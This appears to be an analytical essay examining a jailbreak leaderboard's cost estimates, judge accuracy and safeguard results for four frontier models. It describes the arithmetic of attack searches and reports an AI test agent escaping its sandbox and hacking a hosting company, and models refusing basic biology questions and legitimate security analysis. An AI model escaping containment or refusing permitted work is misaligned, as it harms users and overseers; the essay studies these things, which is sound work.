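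On a looser reading, the sentence could be true of an attack that got a few harmful answers about biology, but not reliably. However, the $58 is not an estimate of what that attack would cost. The same announcement describes "hundreds of reliable jailbreaks" against the two weaker models and lists biological threats among the areas where they got past the safeguards. "Hundreds" is right, but the list should leave out biology. This is a serious mistake in a document written for policymakers, because someone who read only the announcement would think that Grok 4.5 gives dependable help with biological weapons to anyone with $58 and FAR.AI's tools, when biology was the one domain where Grok's safeguards held in the test.

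### Earlier models from the same companies

Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, which FAR.AI tested about two weeks before their successors, also withstood all 1,500 variants. Anthropic and OpenAI therefore each have two models in a row with no universal jailbreaks in any domain, which makes it less likely that the newest ones passed because of a quirk of one release. FAR.AI tested only one Gemini model, so Google's models can't be compared this way.

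Grok changed between versions, only partly for the better. Of the expert's variants, 10 were universal jailbreaks for biology on Grok 4.3 and none were on Grok 4.5. FAR.AI ran the same variants on both versions, so chance is a poor explanation. If the versions were equally vulnerable, each of the 10 variants that worked on only one version would be equally likely to work on either, and the probability that all 10 would work on the same one is about 0.2% (2 × 0.5^10).

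In the other four domains, Grok 4.5 had about as many universal jailbreaks as Grok 4.3, or more, and random search found more of them overall. Timm and colleagues don't explain the increase. Grok 4.3 had a lower output limit (8,192 tokens, against 30,000 for Grok 4.5), but that limit cut off too few answers to explain much of the increase. SpaceXAI appears to have fixed the biology safeguards but released its new flagship model with the other four domains at least as exposed as before.

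## What does the price of a jailbreak measure?

FAR.AI prices a jailbreak in two ways, which give different amounts. The first divides the money FAR.AI spent testing a model by the number of universal jailbreaks it found, which gives an average cost of $58 for Grok 4.5 and $278 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. The second, the sequential-attacker cost in its technical report, models an attacker who screens variants cheaply, confirms the survivors and stops at the first universal jailbreak. By this measure, Grok costs between $102 and $206 to break and Gemini between $307 and $581, depending on the domain. The figure of more than $14,000 for Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol also comes from the second measure, although FAR.AI usually quotes it next to results from the first.

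### The average cost

Both averages come from the 1,000 variants that FAR.AI drew at random, 63 of which broke Grok and 18 Gemini. FAR.AI therefore spent about $3,650 testing Grok (63 × $58) and $5,000 testing Gemini (18 × $278). Gemini's average is 4.8 times Grok's, with a factor of 3.5 from having fewer jailbreaks and a factor of 1.4 from the higher cost of testing. The second factor reflects API prices and the length of the replies, and has little to do with safeguards. If Google halved its prices, the measured cost of breaking Gemini would also halve.

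FAR.AI treats the average as the cruder measure because a real attacker needs only one jailbreak. But for an attacker who tries variants at random, the average is a good estimate of what the first success costs. Grok's pool has 63 working variants, so such an attacker pays about 1/63 of the total cost to find the first one.

The averages are imprecise. The confidence interval for Gemini's success rate runs from 1.1% to 2.8%, so a different random draw of variants could easily have produced an average between about $180 and $450. The same calculation for Grok gives a range of $46 to $73.

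The $24 figure for Grok in cyber is the money spent on cyber alone divided by the number of cyber jailbreaks. The $58 figure includes the cost of testing every variant in all five domains, including biology, where FAR.AI found no jailbreaks. An attacker interested only in cyber would not need to pay for testing in the other four.

An average over several domains is easy to misread. Antipov (2026), a news item on the Russian site SecurityLab, is headlined *Инструкция по созданию ядерной бомбы за 58 долларов* ("Instructions for building a nuclear bomb for $58"), but the $58 is an average that also covers other domains. For Grok, the sequential-attacker cost in the radiological and nuclear domain is $136. Either sum buys a way to get detailed answers, correct or not, to most questions in a domain.

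### The cost to an attacker who stops at one

The next table compares the costs for a sequential attacker and a "blind" attacker, who skips the cheap screen and runs the full test on every variant.

| Risk domain | Grok 4.5, with screening | Grok 4.5, blind | Gemini 3.1 Pro, with screening | Gemini 3.1 Pro, blind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical | $102 | $719 | $307 | $3,300 |
| Radiological and nuclear | $136 | $838 | $393 | $2,800 |
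| Explosives | $164 | $925 | $316 | $1,900 |
| Cyber | $206 | $954 | $581 | $6,200 |
| Biological | over $14,200 | over $14,200 | over $14,200 | over $14,200 |

FAR.AI's statement that both models broke for under $300 is true of Gemini only by average cost. By sequential-attacker cost, even Gemini's cheapest domain comes to $307. That $7 difference is minor, because small changes to the cost model's assumptions change the result by more. The difference for Grok matters more. Its cheapest domain is cyber by average cost but chemical by sequential-attacker cost, so the choice of measure would change which domain a developer fixed first.

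FAR.AI also rates safeguards as weak if they cost under $500 to break, moderate if they cost $500 to $5,000, and strong if they cost more. These ratings depend on the assumed attacker as well as the model. With screening, Gemini's cyber safeguards are moderate. Against a blind attacker, they would be strong, and every Grok domain except biology would rise from weak to moderate.

### How the formula works

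The sequential-attacker cost multiplies four quantities:

cost = c × [K₁ + s(K − K₁)] × V/W × D

The first, c, is the average price of one attempt, meaning one jailbroken request sent to the target model. FAR.AI calculates it from the number of tokens used and the developer's API price.

The bracket is the average number of attempts per variant. The attacker first screens each variant with K₁ = 8 attempts, and the variant passes if at least half succeed. The share that pass, s, go on to the confirmation test of K = 103 attempts. The first eight count toward that total, so each of these variants needs 95 more. If one variant in ten passes, the attacker makes 8 + 0.1 × 95 = 17.5 attempts per variant on average, about a sixth of what a blind attacker makes.

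The attacker goes through V/W variants before one is confirmed, where V is the size of the pool and W is the number of variants in it expected to pass both the screen and the confirmation test. With 20 such variants in a pool of 1,000, that is about 50.

D raises the cost when the successful variants resemble each other.

Suppose an attempt costs 5 cents, one variant in ten survives the screen, 20 in 1,000 are universal, and D is 4. Testing a variant then costs about 88 cents, testing 50 costs $44, and the correction raises this to $175. These inputs are invented, but the result falls within Grok's range.

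#### Where the 103 attempts come from

An attacker who sees a variant succeed on six of eight requests can't be sure that it will keep working three times out of four. FAR.AI uses a standard formula for the size of a test that can tell a true success rate of τ from one that is better by a margin δ:

K = [(z_α √(τ(1 − τ)) + z_β √((τ + δ)(1 − τ − δ))) / δ]²

Here τ is 0.75, the threshold for a universal jailbreak, and δ is 0.10. FAR.AI allows a 5% chance of accepting a variant that works 75% of the time, and wants an 80% chance of accepting one that works 85% of the time. The normal distribution gives z_α = 1.645 and z_β = 0.842 for those probabilities. The two terms in the numerator are 1.645 × 0.433 = 0.712 and 0.842 × 0.357 = 0.301. Their sum, 1.013, divided by 0.10 and squared, is 102.6, which rounds up to 103. Each domain has only 72 attacker goals, so an attacker following this plan would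 have to repeat some or write more.

FAR.AI sets a much easier pass mark than this calculation assumes. Keeping the false-acceptance rate at 5% would require about 85 successes in 103. The cost model requires only 78 (75% of 103, rounded up), which a variant with a true rate of exactly 75% reaches nearly half the time. An adjustment before the confirmation step offsets this slightly. FAR.AI counts a measured success rate of 50% or less as zero and one of 90% or more as certain, with a sliding scale in between. After the adjustment, a variant measured at 70% has about a 1% chance of confirmation, one at 75% about 37%, and one at 80% about 97%, so the model is close to a simple cut-off a little above 75%.

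The table of costs also shows how much the screen saves. In Grok's chemical domain, the screening attacker pays 14% of what the blind attacker pays, which implies about 15 attempts per variant and a survival rate of about 7%. In cyber, the screening attacker pays 22%, which implies about 22 attempts per variant and a survival rate of 15%. Cyber comes out more expensive partly because more of its variants look promising after eight attempts, and the attacker pays to check them all.

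#### Ten jailbreaks or one jailbreak ten times?

FAR.AI uses D because ten working variants may exploit ten different weaknesses or the same one. It measures how similar two variants are by their overlap, ρ, which is the number of techniques they share divided by the number that appear in either, excluding techniques that every variant uses. If two variants have four techniques each and share two of them, their overlap is 2/6, or one third.

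If n variants all work equally well and every pair has the same overlap ρ, the correction simplifies to D = 1 + (n − 1)ρ. For ten jailbreaks with nothing in common, D is 1, which leaves the cost unchanged, and for ten copies of one jailbreak, D is 10. If ten in a pool of 1,000 work, then under the formula the attacker goes through the equivalent of 100 variants in the first case and 1,000 in the second.

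This does not fit the attacker FAR.AI describes, who tries variants in random order and stops at the first that works. If ten of 1,000 variants work, that attacker will try about 91 on average (1,001/11) to find one that works, whether or not the ten are copies of each other. Copies scattered through the pool therefore count as separate needles, not as the single, slightly bigger needle to which FAR.AI compares them.

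Two better arguments for counting copies differently are that a developer can block ten copies with one fix, and that a success rate that depends on one idea might have been zero if FAR.AI had left that idea out of its toolkit. These are good reasons to report diversity alongside the cost, but they don't make the search more expensive.

The effect is large. In cyber, Grok's sequential-attacker cost is nearly nine times its average cost ($206 against $24), although a variant that went through all three of FAR.AI's rounds took 104 attempts, almost the same as the 103 in the model. FAR.AI saved some money by dropping weak variants after its second round, but not nearly enough to explain the gap. If both costs come from the random pool, D must account for most of it.

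The correction also hides differences between weak models. With an overlap of one quarter and a pool of 1,000, V/W × D is about 292 for a model with 18 working variants and about 262 for one with 63. The second model has three and a half times as many jailbreaks but comes out only 10% cheaper to break. For an attacker searching at random with this toolkit, the plain average is probably the better estimate, and Grok's true cost in the domains that broke is likely well below $102 to $206.

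### What the $14,200 stands for

The formula doesn't work for a model with no universal jailbreaks, because W is close to zero and the cost becomes infinite. FAR.AI replaces W with a small positive number from the "rule of three", a shortcut for estimating how common something might be when a test has found none. If a share p of variants worked, the chance of drawing 1,000 and seeing no success would be (1 − p)^1000. That chance falls to 5% when p is about 0.3%, or three in 1,000. So after 1,000 failures, FAR.AI can be 95% confident that fewer than about three variants in 1,000 work. (The upper limit of 0.4% in the earlier results table comes from a two-sided interval, which is slightly wider.) At 0.3%, an attacker would need to try about 334 variants on average to find one that works.

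The $14,200 is the cost of going through those 334, so it depends directly on how much testing FAR.AI did. With the same safeguards, the same method would have given a floor of $1,420 if FAR.AI had stopped after 100 variants without a success, and $142,000 if it had stopped after 10,000. The true cost could be slightly above the floor or a thousand times higher. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* confusingly describes the result as "no universal jailbreak found below an estimated $14,000", as if FAR.AI had kept searching until it had spent that much.

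FAR.AI also writes that it is 95% confident an attacker would have to spend "at least" the stated amount, but this bound applies to the average cost across attackers. If exactly 0.3% of variants worked, 63% of attackers would succeed for less than the average cost, half would succeed for less than about $9,800, and about 3% would find a jailbreak within their first ten tries.

#### Can the floor be reconstructed?

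Dividing $14,200 by 334 gives about $42.50 for each variant. At 103 attempts per variant, that is 41 cents an attempt. At the eight attempts of the screen, it would be more than $5 an attempt, which is implausible for a short text exchange. FAR.AI seems, then, to have charged its imaginary attacker for the full confirmation test on every variant, though the whole point of this attacker is to avoid that. (This assumes the pool of 1,000 random variants. With all 1,500, the figures would be 28 cents and about $3.50.)

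FAR.AI's checks support this reading. When it varied the screen from no attempts to 30, the floor stayed between $13,900 and $14,200, while Gemini's typical cost fell from $3,300 without a screen to $393 with the usual eight attempts. A screen should save even more on Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, where almost every variant fails. The floor does fall to $12,500 when a variant has to succeed on seven of the eight attempts. The formula would give that figure if 87% of variants passed the screen, which would be plausible for a working jailbreak but not for the hundreds of failures an attacker discards before finding one.

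The floor is also the same for all four models, including Grok and Gemini in biology, although the formula is supposed to use each model's own price per attempt. FAR.AI spent about $3,650 on a random search of at least 40,000 attempts on Grok, so each attempt cost at most about 9 cents on average. At that price, testing 334 variants with 103 attempts each would cost about $3,100. Running only the eight-attempt screen would cost about $250, plus the cost of confirming any survivors. Both figures are far below $14,200. FAR.AI may have applied one price to every model, perhaps the price for an expensive model.

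The revised technical report gives the rule of three and the general formula, but does not explain why the floor ignores the saving from screening or why it is the same for every model. Someone with FAR.AI's token records could quickly answer both questions.

If almost no variants survive the screen and everything else stays the same, the minimum cost for an attacker who screens variants drops to 8/103 of its published value, or about $1,100. This is still 11 times the cost of Grok's cheapest domain but less than four times that of Gemini's. Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol would be no weaker than before, but the published test would support a much lower minimum cost for breaking them.

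### Is the gap really a hundredfold?

In its launch post, FAR.AI reports a more than hundredfold spread between the models, "from $58 to more than $14,000". The top figure, $14,200, is 245 times Grok's $58 but only 51 times Gemini's $278, so even by FAR.AI's own numbers the hundredfold gap applies to Grok alone. Both ratios also compare different measures, since $14,200 is a floor for a sequential attacker, while $58 and $278 are average costs.

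Using the same measure on both sides changes the result a good deal:

| Comparison with the unbroken models | Grok 4.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Published floor ÷ average cost | 245 | 51 |
| Published floor ÷ sequential-attacker cost (range over four domains) | 69–139 | 24–46 |
| Published floor ÷ blind-attacker cost (same range) | 15–20 | 2–7 |
| Random-search success rate ÷ upper limit of 0.3% | 21 | 6 |
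| Expert-guided success rate ÷ upper limit of 0.6% | about 130 | about 77 |

The third row is probably the fairest of the three that use dollars, since the floor appears to include the cost of 103 attempts per variant, as the blind-attacker cost does. The last two rows don't use dollars, so differences in API prices don't affect them. They compare the share of variants that broke each weaker model in at least one domain with the highest rate consistent with the failures against Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. That rate is three in 1,000 for random search and three in 500 for the expert's pool.

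All these ratios are minimums, because nobody knows whether any variant in the toolkit would work on the two unbroken models. A hundredfold gap is quite possible. The expert-guided results support a gap that large for Grok better than the dollar figures do, though the rule of three assumes random draws. For Gemini, no row has a ratio as high as 100.

### What moves when the assumptions change

FAR.AI recalculated the sequential-attacker cost under many settings, changing one assumption at a time. It reported each model's median cost across the five domains, which is $164 for Grok and $393 for Gemini at the usual settings.

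The screen affected the price most. As its length varied from no attempts to 30, Grok's median ranged from $122 to $925 and Gemini's from $285 to $3,300. The cheapest screens had between one and five attempts, so the eight that FAR.AI assumes cost slightly more than necessary. As the share of attempts a variant must pass in the screen varied from 10% to 85%, Grok's median ranged from $120 to $313 and Gemini's from $325 to $901.

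The confirmation test grows from 21 attempts at a margin δ of 20 percentage points to 441 at 5 points, and costs rise roughly in proportion. The adjustment to measured success rates had almost no effect.

When FAR.AI raised the threshold for a universal jailbreak from 60% to 90%, the measured cost fell, even though a more reliable jailbreak must be harder to find. The drop comes from how the cost is measured, and an attacker who wanted a more reliable jailbreak would not really pay less. With the margin fixed at 10 points, the formula for K requires 142 attempts at a threshold of 60% but only 25 at 90%, so confirming a jailbreak costs much less. Fewer variants pass at 90%, which should make the search longer, but fewer successes also mean a smaller D, which probably cancels much of the increase.

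FAR.AI reports that under every setting Grok was the cheapest model to break, Gemini came next, and the other two kept their strong rating. The order of the models is therefore much more trustworthy than the estimated costs. But every recalculation used the same variants, measured success rates and API prices, and FAR.AI did not try leaving out D or changing how it computes the floor, so the analysis can't show whether the formula itself is sound.

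### What the price leaves out

The dollar figures cover only API use, not the work of building the tools FAR.AI used. FAR.AI acknowledges that the figures assume an attacker who already has those tools, and that for anyone else they show only relative difficulty. According to the launch post, someone could find the building blocks of some successful jailbreaks in about fifteen minutes of searching. It is harder to tell a useful answer from a confident but useless one, which an attacker has to do hundreds of times. FAR.AI's automated judges did this, but the formula counts only the target model's tokens, so the price excludes the cost of running the judges.

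Labor may matter most for the unbroken models. According to the notes to The Cognitive Revolution, breaking OpenAI's and Anthropic's models would take a determined expert weeks of work. The expert's pay could easily exceed the API bill.

Other omissions make the price too high. An experienced red-teamer needs so few variants to break Grok or Gemini that the API bill would be a small fraction of the published price. That price also applies only to the first person to find a jailbreak, since an attacker who gets a working one from somebody else pays nothing for the search.

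The price also leaves out account bans, which could change it more than any setting in the formula. In the first round of random search alone, FAR.AI made about 635 attempts for every universal jailbreak it eventually found on Grok, and about 2,200 for every one on Gemini. Most of these attempts failed, and a developer that monitors accounts would have had plenty of chances to notice them. For now, resellers make bans easy to get around. Gleave says that Anthropic has stopped people in China from opening Claude accounts, yet everyone he knows there has one. He proposes a minimum deposit for each account, which would make bans expensive without requiring anyone to prove their identity.

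Suppose a developer banned each account after 100 suspicious attempts and required a $50 deposit for a new one. At FAR.AI's rates, an attacker would need seven accounts to find a jailbreak for Grok and 23 for Gemini, which would require deposits of $350 and $1,150. In both cases, that is more than the average cost FAR.AI reported, even with the model and its filters unchanged.

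## How reliable are the results?

Every count and price on the leaderboard depends on FAR.AI's three automated judges. These judges miss successful attacks far more often than they count failed attacks as successful, so the evidence that attacks broke the safeguards of Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro is stronger than the evidence that safeguards held, especially in biology.

### How often the judges were wrong

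Five members of FAR.AI's red team read 600 replies to jailbreak attempts and labeled whether each one gave harmful help. Of these replies, 400 came from Grok 4.3 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and 200 came from Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5. The labelers were not specialists in weapons or biology. For technical requests, they judged whether a reply was specific and consistent enough for a specialist to check, not whether it was correct.

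A second person labeled a fifth of the replies. The two labels agreed well, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.80. (This measure allows for lucky agreement, so 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement.)

At first, the judges agreed with the human labels on 516 of the 600 replies, or 86%. Reviewers then relabeled the 84 disputed replies without seeing either verdict. They sided with the judges on 18, which raised the agreement to 89%. FAR.AI did not recheck the other 516 replies, so the second review could only improve the judges' score. Since more than a fifth of the disputed human labels were wrong, some of the undisputed ones probably are too.

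After the review, the judges had wrongly accepted 8 of 354 unsuccessful replies (a false-positive rate of 2.3%) and wrongly rejected 58 of 246 harmful ones (a false-negative rate of 23.6%). The false positives are too rare to matter. Even in the chemical domain, where the rate was highest at 7.6%, a variant that never worked would score about 8%, far below the 75% needed to count as a universal jailbreak.

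The false negatives matter much more. The next table shows how far they would lower the measured success rate of a jailbreak that always worked, if the judges were equally likely to miss any harmful reply in a domain.

| Risk domain | Harmful replies in the sample | Missed by the judges | Average score of a jailbreak that always works | True success rate needed to average 75% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
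| Cyber | 44 | 5 (11%) | 89% | 85% |
| Chemical | 42 | 8 (19%) | 81% | 93% |
| Radiological and nuclear | 48 | 11 (23%) | 77% | 97% |
| Explosives | 52 | 14 (27%) | 73% | out of reach |
| Biological | 60 | 20 (33%) | 67% | out of reach |
| All | 246 | 58 (24%) | 76% | 98% |

### Did the test miss jailbreaks in biology?

On this calculation, a perfect biology jailbreak would get credit for about 48 of the 72 goals, six short of the 54 it needs. It would reach 54 by luck only about 8% of the time. FAR.AI's finding that nobody could reliably jailbreak any of the four models in biology might therefore be mostly due to strict judging. In the sample, the judges rejected 40 biology replies, and people found 20 of those harmful.

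But the judges' errors can't be spread that evenly. If they were, universal jailbreaks for explosives would be very rare, yet random search alone found some for both Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The older Grok 4.3 also had ten universal jailbreaks in biology, all from the expert's 500 variants. If only 8% of perfect jailbreaks passed, ten passes would imply that about 120 of those 500 variants were perfect, which is hard to believe.

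The errors more likely cluster in marginal answers. A reply that covers 45% of the details on the rubric fails, even if a human reader would call it harmful, while a reply that covers 90% would still pass if the judges missed a few details. So FAR.AI probably did not overlook a jailbreak that got thorough biology answers from Grok 4.5 or Gemini, but it may well have overlooked some that got thinner but usable ones. The improvement from Grok 4.3 to Grok 4.5 is more certain, because FAR.AI used the same judges on both.

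The false-negative rate also depends on how FAR.AI drew its sample. The judges had accepted about half of the 400 replies from Grok and Gemini and rejected the rest. This is a sensible way to find both kinds of error, but the full test had a different mix. Of the 206 rejected replies, 58 (28%) were harmful. If the judges accepted only 100 of 1,000 replies, the same proportions would give 97 harmful replies accepted and 253 rejected, a false-negative rate of 72%. The real rate was probably much lower than that, since most replies to a weak attack are plain refusals, which are easy to classify. Still, 23.6% is only a rough guide to the share of successes the judges missed across the whole test.

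### Were the judges fair to every model?

FAR.AI responds that the errors don't change the comparison between models. This is convincing for the two models whose safeguards broke. The judges missed 24.7% of harmful replies from Gemini 3.1 Pro and 23.0% from Grok 4.3, so neither developer got much of an advantage.

There is no such rate for the Claude and GPT models, because the final labels included no harmful replies from them. The labelers first marked five GPT-5.5 replies as harmful, but the judges had rejected all five, and the second review agreed with the judges each time. Zero successes in 200 attempts still suggests, by the rule of three, that fewer than about 1.5% of such attempts worked on the two models combined.

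However, the 200 replies probably included none about biology. The whole sample had 80 biology replies, exactly the number that Grok and Gemini alone would supply if FAR.AI had divided their 400 replies equally among the five domains. The sample also includes only one model from the leaderboard's first results, Gemini 3.1 Pro. For Claude Fable 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Grok 4.5, FAR.AI checked an earlier model from the same company, so its error rates for these three are extrapolations.

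### Detailed answers can still be wrong

The judges don't check whether an answer is correct. This would matter a lot if jailbreaks made models less competent, an effect researchers call the jailbreak tax.

Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Jailbreak Tax*, measured it with questions that have known answers. They instructed or trained models to refuse harmless mathematics and biology questions, used eight kinds of jailbreak to get past the refusals, and compared the accuracy of the answers with that of the original model:

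jailbreak tax = (original accuracy − jailbroken accuracy) / original accuracy

The researchers counted only questions that the jailbroken model answered, so refusals did not affect the result. The worst attack, in which a second model keeps rewriting the request, reduced the accuracy of Meta's Llama 3.1 70B on grade-school math by 91%, from 94% to about 8%. Other attacks barely reduced accuracy, and how often an attack got answers did not predict how good those answers were. A larger version of Llama did no better. Claude 3.5 Haiku, tested on math problems reworded to sound sinister, lost up to 26% of its accuracy.

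A year later, four Anthropic researchers got a very different result with newer models. *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested 28 jailbreaks on five Claude models, using five multiple-choice tests of scientific knowledge and reasoning. The weakest model, Haiku 4.5, lost 33.1% of its accuracy on average, and Opus 4.6 lost 7.7% when allowed to reason at length. Much of the difference came from jailbreaks that encode the request, because weaker models often failed to decode it.

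The two studies conflict less than their headline numbers suggest. They used different generations of models, and the attacks that reduced performance most in the first study reworded the question, which can easily change its meaning. The later study, by Zhu and colleagues, is the better guide to FAR.AI's results. It placed each question in a fixed template, as FAR.AI did, and Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro are much closer in ability to the newer Claude models it tested than to Llama 3.1. However, neither study included a Grok or Gemini model.

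FAR.AI slightly overstates its case when it says that the jailbreak tax, the performance a model loses when jailbroken, disappears as models become more capable. Opus 4.6 lost between nothing and about 25% depending on the test, with the largest losses on tasks that require reasoning. In a preliminary trial of a longer task that the model carried out as an agent, some of the jailbreaks reduced its performance by 40% on average. Multiple-choice tests may also understate the tax, because a confused model can still guess the right letter but can't guess a working laboratory procedure.

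Suppose a model without safeguards would answer 80% of an attacker's technical questions correctly. With no tax, a universal jailbreak that just meets the 75% mark would get correct answers to 60% of the questions. A tax of 7.7% would reduce that to 55%, and a tax of 33.1% would reduce it to 40%. The attacker would also have to work out which answers were wrong, which is hardest for the people who most need a model's help.

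The cheap jailbreaks for Grok and Gemini may therefore be somewhat less useful than their success rates suggest. That doesn't excuse the safeguards, because even a large loss of capability would leave an attacker with many correct answers, and Zhu and colleagues advise developers not to rely on it for protection. FAR.AI plans to assess answer quality in later versions of the leaderboard.

### Attacks outside the test

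FAR.AI used only static attacks in ordinary chats. An adaptive attacker can try every technique in FAR.AI's toolkit and then improve on whichever comes closest to working. Models that fail the static test are therefore also vulnerable to adaptive attacks, and models that pass may be too.

Other evidence suggests that attackers can eventually break even the best safeguards. Davies reported that his team at the UK AI Security Institute had jailbroken every frontier model it tested. Zhu and colleagues ran an automated attack that adapts to the filters it faces. The attack got past Anthropic's filters on 92 to 100% of harmful biology prompts, depending on which of three earlier Claude models they used, and hardly reduced the quality of the answers.

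On August 3, within days of the leaderboard's launch, Barton-Cooper and Gleave wrote that a universal jailbreak had obtained help with cyberattacks from GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the leaderboard's two winners. This doesn't contradict FAR.AI's result, which covers 1,500 particular variants, but it shows that a buyer would be wrong to take "no universal jailbreak found" to mean that none exists.

FAR.AI doesn't claim otherwise, and it mentions in *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* that it deliberately held some attacks back.

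The results are even less informative about agents, which use tools and work through long tasks. An agent that reads web pages and files gives an attacker more places to hide instructions, and one that can run software may do damage directly. But a long task gives monitors more chances to detect its purpose, and the 40% loss in Anthropic's trial suggests that jailbroken agents may work badly. FAR.AI's data can't show which of these effects is larger, or whether the four models would rank in the same order when used as agents.

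### Google DeepMind's objection

Rohin Shah, who directs AGI safety and alignment at Google DeepMind, responded that FAR.AI's results are not "a comprehensive assessment of Gemini's safety and security", because some jailbreaks are more severe than others. He added that Google tests its models extensively for severe misuse and protects them with several layers of safeguards.

FAR.AI would agree that the assessment is not comprehensive. Shah's point about severity is more interesting, because FAR.AI gives every attacker goal the same weight. In the chemical domain, the 36 technical goals from the DeepHarm dataset are split equally into six groups. One group covers chemical warfare agents, while others cover corrosive substances and volatile organic compounds. A jailbreak can fail on up to 18 of a domain's 72 goals and still count as universal, so one that failed on all six warfare-agent goals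 could qualify. FAR.AI also chose goals for their clear malicious purpose rather than for the greatest possible harm. It reasoned that the most extreme requests may be easier for safeguards to detect, and that attackers would want help with many less extreme ones.

A developer that concentrated its defenses on the worst requests could therefore do badly on this test while blocking what it cares about most. Gemini's results partly fit that description, since its safeguards held in biology, which developers have generally treated as the top priority.

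But Shah did not say which of Gemini's jailbreaks were minor, although FAR.AI gave the companies an unredacted report before publication. Nearly half of the expert's 500 variants were universal on Gemini in at least one domain. Low severity could explain that result only if almost all of those variants worked mainly on the milder goals. Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol faced the same goals, and neither had any universal jailbreaks. Shah's objection is a good reason not to treat every jailbreak in FAR.AI's count as equally dangerous, but it doesn't explain the gap between Gemini and the other two models.

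FAR.AI could largely settle the matter by publishing success rates for each group of goals, and doing so would not reveal how any attack works. The severity scale Ferreira described would also help, because FAR.AI's count mainly measures how widely a jailbreak applies rather than how much capability it unlocks.

### Blocking harmless questions

A model that refused every request would tie for first place on the leaderboard. FAR.AI sends only harmful requests, so a developer's ranking doesn't drop if its filters also block legitimate requests from students, doctors and security engineers.

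This is a real concern for Claude Fable 5. The model came out on June 9, 2026, and by the next day The News International had reported on its refusals in *Why Anthropic’s Mythos-class Claude Fable 5 refuses to answer basic biology questions* (2026). The Verge found that the model would not describe a cell membrane or explain what mitochondria do, according to 凤凰网's *Anthropic最强AI模型Claude Fable 5拒绝回答基础生物问题* (2026) ("Anthropic's most powerful AI model, Claude Fable 5, refuses to answer basic biology questions"). It also declined questions about the causes of hay fever, how asthma drugs work and how bacteria become resistant to antibiotics. Anthropic's system passed these questions to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, which usually answered them in full. An Anthropic spokesperson said the company had deliberately blocked most questions about biological research because the new model was capable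 enough to help with dangerous experiments.

Gleave ran into the same filter. He told The Cognitive Revolution that when he asked Claude Fable 5 how sake is fermented, the system treated this as a biology question and switched him to Opus.

In August, Anthropic narrowed the filter. *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the change cut blocked biology questions by about 85%, while virology and toxicology remained off limits. 凤凰网's *Anthropic优化Claude Fable 5模型生物安全机制，减少85%误拦截* (2026) ("Anthropic improves Claude Fable 5's biosafety mechanism, cutting mistaken blocks by 85%") attributes the figure to Anthropic's own tests and adds that requests for specialist biology research and drug development still face restrictions.

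FAR.AI tested Claude Fable 5 in the week of July 13, about three weeks before Anthropic replaced the filter, so the biology result applies to the old one. The new filter may be just as strong against real attacks, since Anthropic says it separates harmless from dangerous questions more accurately, but the July test didn't cover it.

Overblocking in biology doesn't fully explain Claude Fable 5's score. The Verge found the model much more willing to discuss chemistry and computer security, and it had no universal jailbreaks in those domains either.

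There is less evidence on legitimate security work, and it concerns hosted models in general. After an OpenAI test agent broke out of its restricted environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, OpenAI's investigators needed help analyzing the attack. According to the notes to The Cognitive Revolution, the investigators had to use an open-weight model because the closed ones refused. Refusals like these can lead even careful users to choose models with weaker safeguards.

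A fairer ranking would report how many harmful requests each model blocks and how many harmless ones it answers. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) introduced an index in December that measures both. FAR.AI could do the same by adding harmless questions from each domain to its next round, which would cost little compared with running 1,500 jailbreaks.

### Can outsiders check the results?

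Much of the method is public, but the technical report's charts identify some techniques only by number. Outsiders can check the arithmetic, but they can't check how the models' replies were judged without seeing those replies and the redacted variants that prompted them.

Researchers and officials who request the unredacted report must give their name, organization and intended use, and FAR.AI decides who gets a copy. This is reasonable for material that could help attackers, but it means most readers have to trust FAR.AI's account.

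No outside group appears to have published a repeat of the test. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* is an independent evaluation with its own attacks, so it can support or challenge FAR.AI's general findings but can't verify FAR.AI's counts. Gray Swan also keeps its test items private, in its case to keep them out of developers' training data.

Even someone with the full report could not reproduce the July results exactly, because the companies have had time to change their filters, as Anthropic did in August. If a researcher repeated the test on Gemini 3.1 Pro today and found fewer jailbreaks, the reason could be that FAR.AI overcounted or that Google has since improved its filters.

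A better check would use the replies FAR.AI collected at the time. An independent group, such as the UK AI Security Institute, could have specialists in each domain score a random sample and compare their scores with the judges' verdicts. This would require no new attacks or cooperation from the developers. It could also measure how many replies were correct. If the sample included enough rejected biology answers, it would show whether the safeguards of Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro really withstood the biology attacks.

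## Why did two of the models hold?

Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol seem to have held for different reasons. Anthropic had put very broad filters around Claude Fable 5, which blocked all of FAR.AI's plain harmful requests before the model began to answer. OpenAI filtered GPT-5.6 Sol heavily in biology and cyber but lightly in the other three domains, so either the model's own training or checks that run while it answers must have stopped the attacks there.

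### What the filters blocked

The best clue is in an appendix to the technical report. When FAR.AI sent its 360 attacker goals without a jailbreak, it recorded how often the model developer's API rejected a request before the model produced anything. These rates exclude refusals written by the model itself. The table averages the rates that Timm and colleagues give for the two halves of the test, and marks the domains where random search found a universal jailbreak.

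| Requests blocked, by domain | Grok 4.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | GPT-5.6 Sol | Claude Fable 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biological | 82% | 99% | 90% | 100% |
| Chemical | 39% (broke) | 1% (broke) | 1% | 100% |
| Radiological and nuclear | 6% (broke) | 0% (broke) | 11% | 100% |
| Explosives | 0% (broke) | 0% (broke) | 8% | 100% |
| Cyber | 0% (broke) | 0% (broke) | 88% | 100% |

Nine of the 20 combinations of model and domain had a blocking rate above 80%, and none of those broke. Eight of the other eleven broke, and the three that held all belong to GPT-5.6 Sol.

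This fits the idea that filters provide most of the protection, but doesn't prove it. A company that builds a strong filter for biology has probably also trained its model harder to refuse biology questions, and either measure could explain the result. The 20 combinations also come from only four companies, so they are far from 20 independent cases. The rates describe only plain requests. How often the filters blocked the same requests inside a jailbreak would matter most, but FAR.AI did not publish that rate.

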